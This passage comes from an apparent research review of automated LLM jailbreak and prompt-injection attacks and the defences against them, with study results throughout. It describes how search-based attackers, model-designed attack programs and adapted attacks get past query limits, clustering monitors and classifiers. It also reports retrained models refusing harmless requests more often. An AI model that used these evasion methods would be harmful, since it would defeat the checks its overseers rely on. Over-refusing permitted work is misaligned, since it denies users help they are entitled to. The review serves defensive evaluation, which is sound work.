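Longer conversations did not raise the success rate. This resembles the diminishing returns in PAIR, but another cause here was that two of the attackers tended to stop pressing once they had succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing more.

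The results show that several targets of that generation could be jailbroken without a search algorithm. They leave open whether an algorithm would have helped, because Hagendorff and colleagues neither compared their method with PAIR or TAP nor let the attackers restart failed conversations.

### Models that design the whole attack

A model can also write the search algorithm for another model to use. In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 design complete jailbreak programs, starting from two existing ones. GPT-5 wrote several candidates in each generation, and the best one joined the collection that informed the next. With Mixtral as the attacker, the best program succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama-2-7B, compared with 60% for the method from *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*.

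This gain can't be divided between search and prompt content because GPT-5 changed both at once. One successful program took its initial prompt content from tactics in the published literature, then searched by keeping the most effective prompts and combining parts of them into new ones.

The judge probably inflated the success rate as well. On a sample of 200 replies, it wrongly passed a quarter of those that people considered failures, and the design process favoured whatever this judge scored highly. The attacks on Llama-2-7B still averaged 0.58 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for AutoDAN-Turbo, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

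Yuan and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the system. With a weaker attacker model, the programs still beat the earlier methods. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer, it struggled to produce an equally good program. Removing the better of the two starting programs also hurt results, and the designs stopped improving after the second generation. The attacker model's ability therefore mattered less here than the designer's ability and the human work it started from. A description of the finished attack that listed only its search settings, instructions and attacker model would omit both.

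## What the findings imply for defences

An iterative attack can succeed by making many attempts, learning from the target's replies, reusing tactics that have worked before, or using a capable attacker model. Each route suggests a defence. A developer can limit the number of attempts and make each one less likely to work, give the attacker less useful feedback, filter out familiar attacks, and train the target against strong attackers. All of these have reduced attack success in experiments, but often against attackers that did not try to get around the defence.

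### Fewer attempts and lower success per attempt

The table uses the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K, to show the effect of a tenfold cut in the number of queries (K), the success rate per query (p), or both.

| Success rate per query | 250 queries | 25 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 2.5% |

Either change alone lowers the chance of a jailbreak from 92% to 22%, and the two together lower it to 2.5%. The effects multiply because the chance of success is close to p × K when that product is small.

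A query limit gives much less protection to a target that is easy to break. If each query has a 20% chance of success, an attacker with 25 queries almost always succeeds, and one limited to five still succeeds 67% of the time.

A limit on attempts is further weakened because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. Under the power law that Hughes and colleagues found for best-of-N attacks, with an exponent of 0.3, each tenfold cut in attempts roughly squares the success rate, so 80% becomes 64% and then 41%. A limit mainly protects the requests that were already hard to jailbreak, because attackers break the easy ones within the first few attempts.

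Lowering the success rate per attempt usually means changing the target model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that refusal in the models they studied depends heavily on a single internal feature, which jailbreaks tend to suppress. Their training method finds a feature that the model relies on to refuse, blocks it, and teaches the model to refuse without it. The method repeats this for up to ten rounds, each time blocking all the features found so far, so that the finished model has several separate ways to trigger a refusal.

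Retraining also reduced the success of a best-of-N attack, which makes random changes to the text. After 7,200 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests with the original Llama-2-7B but only 14% with the retrained one. On Gemma-2-2B, the figure fell from 82% to 12%. Retraining had a larger effect than a sixfold difference in attempts, since the attack had already succeeded on 91% of requests with the original Llama-2 after 1,200 attempts.

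Four other training methods left success rates of 20% to 58% on Llama-2 and 8% to 48% on Gemma. All the rates after 7,200 attempts are multiples of 2%, which suggests the test used 50 requests. With so few requests, chance could explain the new method's lead over the best alternative on Llama-2 (14% against 20%), but not the drop from 98%.

This attack has no attacker model and does not adapt after failed attempts, so the results for PAIR matter more here. Coalson and Hong ran PAIR directly against each retrained model, using 200 requests. PAIR's average success rate over five models fell from 24% to 2%, while the other training methods left it between 9% and 18%. PAIR ran with its default settings, so these results do not cover an attacker who knew how the models had been trained and designed an attack accordingly. The models were also small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and did not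 reason before answering.

The retraining sometimes made models refuse harmless requests. On 50 requests that only sound harmful, the original Llama-2 complied 72% of the time and the retrained one 46%. Qwen2.5-14B hardly changed, going from 94% to 96%.

### Attackers with many accounts

A query limit on each account only works if extra accounts are hard to get. With a limit of 25 queries and a success rate of 0.1% per query, an attacker with one account has a 2.5% chance of success, while an attacker with 40 accounts has a 63% chance. Identity checks and payment can make accounts harder to get, but an attacker can still use several.

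Developers can instead look for signs of an attack across all accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor designed to detect iterative attacks by the many similar queries they send. The monitor groups queries with similar meanings, whoever sent them. Once a group has five queries, a language model reads a sample of them together and decides whether they look like an attack. If they do, the monitor blocks every later query that falls into the group.

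Sabolić and colleagues tested two attacks against a classifier that judged each query by itself, using 35 harmful requests. PAIR, with up to 9,600 queries per request, found a prompt that got past the classifier for 80% of requests. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), which learns only whether the classifier blocked each query, did so for 77%. Adding the group monitor cut these figures to 9% and 0%. These percentages count any query that gets through as a success, whether or not a model would have answered it, so they aren't comparable with the success rates in other studies.

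This protection raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 0.35% with the classifier alone to 3.5% with the combined system. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean 35,000 wrongly blocked prompts instead of 3,500. Many people innocently ask similar questions, which can fall into a blocked group. An attacker sending only 0.1% of the traffic could deliberately raise the share of harmless prompts blocked by about 5 percentage points.

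When Sabolić and colleagues adapted the two attacks to the monitor, the attacks' success rates rose to between 97% and 100%. The monitor therefore stops standard attack programs but not attackers who adapt to it. Monitors that link queries by something other than their meaning might have different weaknesses.

Limits and monitors on the real service don't cover attempts that an attacker makes elsewhere. An attacker can refine a prompt against a substitute, such as an open model or a simulation, and send only the finished version to the real target. GPT-Red did this with the vending machine agent.

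This route depends on how well attacks transfer from one target to another, and many of GPT-Red's early attacks did not transfer. When an attack does transfer, the attacker may need only one query, in which case a query limit is useless but lowering the success rate per query still helps.

### Refusals, hidden reasoning and misleading replies

An attacker can learn from a target's reply whether an attempt worked, and may also learn what to change. A short refusal with the same wording every time shows that the attempt failed but gives very little information about what to change. The experiments with PAIR and TAP suggest that such refusals make refinement harder.

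A refusal that explains exactly which words caused it could help an attacker much more than one that doesn't. Developers have to weigh this risk against the needs of honest users, who may want to know how to rephrase a harmless question. Some attacks also use word probabilities to detect progress even when the model still refuses. Withholding these probabilities affects most users less than withholding explanations.

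Many current models also produce reasoning before they answer, and an attacker who can read it may learn why an attack failed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* measured how much this helps. The attacker, a swarm of agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, had 150 queries for each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attack.

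| Target | Reasoning visible | Reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92% | 100% |

Hiding the reasoning helped all four targets, by 6 points on average. The 12-point gain for Gemini 3.8 Flash is slightly less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it. The evidence is stronger for Gemini 4 Argon, which the attacker broke in eight scenarios with visible reasoning and in none with hidden reasoning. That split would occur less than once in 100 tests if visibility made no difference.

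Hiding reasoning is easy, but it doesn't offset the advantage of a better attacker. Even with hidden reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 73% to 34% when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker. These results come from prompt injection, so the effect on jailbreaks may differ.

A target can also give the attacker false feedback. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, compared two ways to handle a harmful reply that a filter has caught. The usual way is to replace it with a refusal. Their alternative is a misleading reply that sounds cooperative and stays on topic but contains nothing useful.

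Soosahabi and Namsani, who work for the test equipment company Keysight, argue that refusals help an automated attacker because its judge can easily recognize them. The attacker can discard these failures and keep trying, and if the filter ever misses a harmful reply, enough attempts will find one. This is consistent with the evidence that refusals make refinement harder, because a refusal makes it clear that the search should continue but gives the attacker little idea what to change.

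With misleading replies, the attacker's judge will report many successes that aren't real. Suppose the filter misses a share m of harmful replies, the attacker's judge recognizes a share r of the real successes, and it mistakes a share g of the misleading replies for successes. In the worst case for the defender, where the model behind the filter would answer every request, the share of reported successes that are real is

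m × r / (m × r + g × (1 − m)).

If a filter misses 5% of harmful replies and replaces the rest with misleading ones, and the attacker's judge accepts 90% of the real successes and 70% of the misleading replies, only 6% of the reported successes are real. An attacker who can check one of them by hand has at most a 6% chance of finding a real jailbreak, however many queries the program sends. With ten checks, the limit rises to 48%. The defence therefore depends on checks being slow or expensive, and it would do little against an attacker who can test results automatically, for example by seeing whether an agent made a particular tool call.

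Soosahabi and Namsani tested this with PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo and GPTFuzz, which generates variations on existing jailbreak templates. Each program attacked two weak models protected by Llama Guard, using 50 requests per model. When Llama Guard replaced harmful replies with refusals, 41 of the 300 runs produced a verified jailbreak. When it triggered misleading replies instead, only one run did. PAIR's success rate fell from 10% to 0% on both models.

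Misdirection stopped PAIR mainly by ending its search too early. In 90 of its 100 runs, PAIR's judge accepted a misleading reply and the search ended. An attacker that expected false successes could continue past them. Gong and colleagues found that continuing recovered some, but far from all, of the success that X-Teaming lost when they misled its judge.

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar defence called ProAct. Whenever the target refuses a harmful request, one model writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. A second model checks whether the reply is convincing and sends it back for revision if it isn't. On HarmBench requests, with Qwen2.5-32B as the target, PAIR's success rate fell from 46% to 4% and TAP's from 67% to 12%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 99% to 64%.

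ProAct may be less effective against X-Teaming because it acts only after the target refuses. An attack that moves gradually through a conversation can get useful answers without triggering a refusal. Combining ProAct with other defences helps. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, X-Teaming succeeded on 14% of HarmBench requests when only a filter on the target's replies was used, 13% with only ProAct, and 1% with both.

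The ProAct figures are hard to interpret because they come from the attack programs' own reports of success, and a program misled by the defence should report a success even though its attack failed. Soosahabi and Namsani's results are more trustworthy in this respect because they checked the final replies separately.

Neither study shows how misleading replies affect innocent users. Filters and models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and the person asking would get plausible nonsense instead of a clear refusal. Zhao and colleagues found no loss on a test of instruction following, but ordinary instructions rarely trigger refusals. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that people may need a clear refusal, and suggest that misdirection suits systems in which only software reads the reply.

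### Filters and training on known attacks

Filters work best on attacks that resemble those they were designed to catch. In the 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues tested two early defences. The first, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It catches GCG's gibberish, but PAIR writes fluent prompts, and its success rate on Vicuna fell only from 88% to 81%. The second, SmoothLLM, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and bases its output on how the target responds to most of them. It cut PAIR's success rate to 39%.

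Llama Guard gave only limited protection against TAP. In Mehrotra and colleagues' test on Claude 3 Opus, TAP's success rate was 44% with Llama Guard and 60% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

These tests used attacks that predated the defence or weren't adapted to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that this makes defences look much stronger than they are, because a real attacker can study a defence before choosing how to attack it. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and gave it plenty of computation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

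Two of the 12 defences show how misleading a fixed set of test attacks can be. Both change the prompt to remind the model which instructions come from the user. The fixed attacks in a standard prompt injection benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an attack that searched for new wording succeeded more than 95% of the time. People also beat both defences in a competition with over 500 participants, finding 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

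Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train the target model on examples of attacks, and none was robust to new attacks. A model may learn to recognize the examples without learning to resist attacks in general.

Nasr and colleagues show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how much time or computation this takes. They set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all. A defence that takes days instead of minutes to break could still deter casual misuse, but that would not justify the near-zero attack success rates reported in the original papers.

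Researchers have continued to test defences with fixed attacks. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which rewrites each prompt before the target receives it, was tested only with attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. The paper acknowledges this limitation and calls an attacker who knows about the defence a realistic threat.

The strongest filters today are classifiers trained for the task. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with, and they screen both the user's prompts and the model's replies. A bug bounty programme paid people to find weaknesses in these classifiers. According to Sabolić and colleagues, no participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across many harmful requests.

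Sabolić and colleagues report that BPJ, an automated search method, has defeated classifiers that had resisted human red-teaming, even though its only feedback from each query is whether the classifier blocked it. Withholding feedback therefore gives developers limited protection, because an attacker can always tell whether a filter blocked a query.

However, BPJ needs many queries. Sabolić and colleagues allowed it 250,000 per request in their tests. A strong classifier can therefore make monitoring more useful by forcing the attacker to send enough queries to be noticed. The adapted attacks show that monitoring can also fail, but the attacker then has to defeat both defences.

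### Training against stronger attackers

Developers can also train a model against an attacker that keeps finding new attacks. In a controlled experiment by Wallace and colleagues, models trained against an attacker that learned alongside them were more robust to prompt injections absent from their training than models trained against fixed attackers. This suggests that the variety and difficulty of the attacks matter, not just their number.

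OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In one test, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models in competition scenarios that the developers had kept out of training. Its success rate fell with each successive model and was under 4% on GPT-5.6. Resistance to a different kind of attack, which GPT-Red had discovered, rose from 5% with GPT-5.1 to 96% with GPT-5.6. Other training also changed between those two models, so the improvement may not be entirely due to GPT-Red.

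The figure of under 4% is an average across attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The real rate after 25 attempts would be lower if some scenarios were much harder than others, but it could still be well above 4%.

GPT-5.6 also did less well on harder tests, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. For these tests, Wallace and colleagues had set aside GPT-Red's most successful attacks, along with whole datasets and one type of task, agentic coding. The model resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, apart from one scoring error, but those attacks were fixed and aimed at older models.

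GPT-Red produced the training attacks and was also the attacker in the main test, so an attacker that uses different strategies might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection, although Wallace and colleagues plan to train GPT-Red more on jailbreaks that seek harmful content. The results make it plausible that the same method would work for jailbreaks, but they don't yet show how well.

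Even a thorough test goes out of date when attackers improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all or nearly all attacks from three Flash models within 150 queries. Two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, succeeded against it in about 3% of scenarios within the same limit, and Argon succeeded against itself in 34% when it had 320 queries. A developer who had tested only with the Flash models might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

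The capability-gap curve gives a rough idea of how quickly a test result could become outdated as attacker models improve. If an attack succeeds on 5% of requests with an attacker that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro, the curve predicts a success rate of about 23% with an attacker that scores 73%. Some targets fall far from the curve, so its predictions can justify retesting but can't replace it.

A developer should repeat such tests when a clearly better open model appears, even if the target hasn't changed. Anyone can run an open model without a company monitoring its use, and people can modify it so that it doesn't refuse.

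### What a robustness report should state

A success rate means little without a description of the attack that produced it. The table lists the details readers need to interpret or compare results.

| Part of the test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attacker model | Name and version, any special training, and how often it refused or produced unusable output |
| Attacker system prompt | Tactics, examples and past successes supplied, and whether the attacker knew about the defence |
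| Search | Streams, depth, branching, pruning, stopping rule, and any memory carried from one request to the next |
| Budget | Maximum queries per request, success rates after several smaller numbers of queries, and any practice on substitute models |
| Judge | Model and scoring rule, error rates against human labels, and whether the same judge guided the attack |
| Access | Whether the attacker could use weights, word probabilities or visible reasoning, and how many accounts it had |

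The report should also state whether a success rate is a share of attempts or a share of requests. GPT-5.6's result shows how different the two can be. A curve of success against the number of queries is better than a single figure, because readers can find the rate for the query limit they consider realistic.

Two kinds of test are worth reporting together. The first gives the attacker a realistic budget and shows how much effort a typical attack takes. The second follows Nasr and colleagues in giving a skilled attacker full knowledge of the defence and ample computation, and shows whether the defence can withstand a determined attacker. Reports of both should include the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses or answers misleadingly, because a system that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test.

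Publishing the full attacker prompt could help real attackers. A developer can instead describe the tactics in general terms and give the exact prompt to independent evaluators, who can rerun the test with other attacker models.
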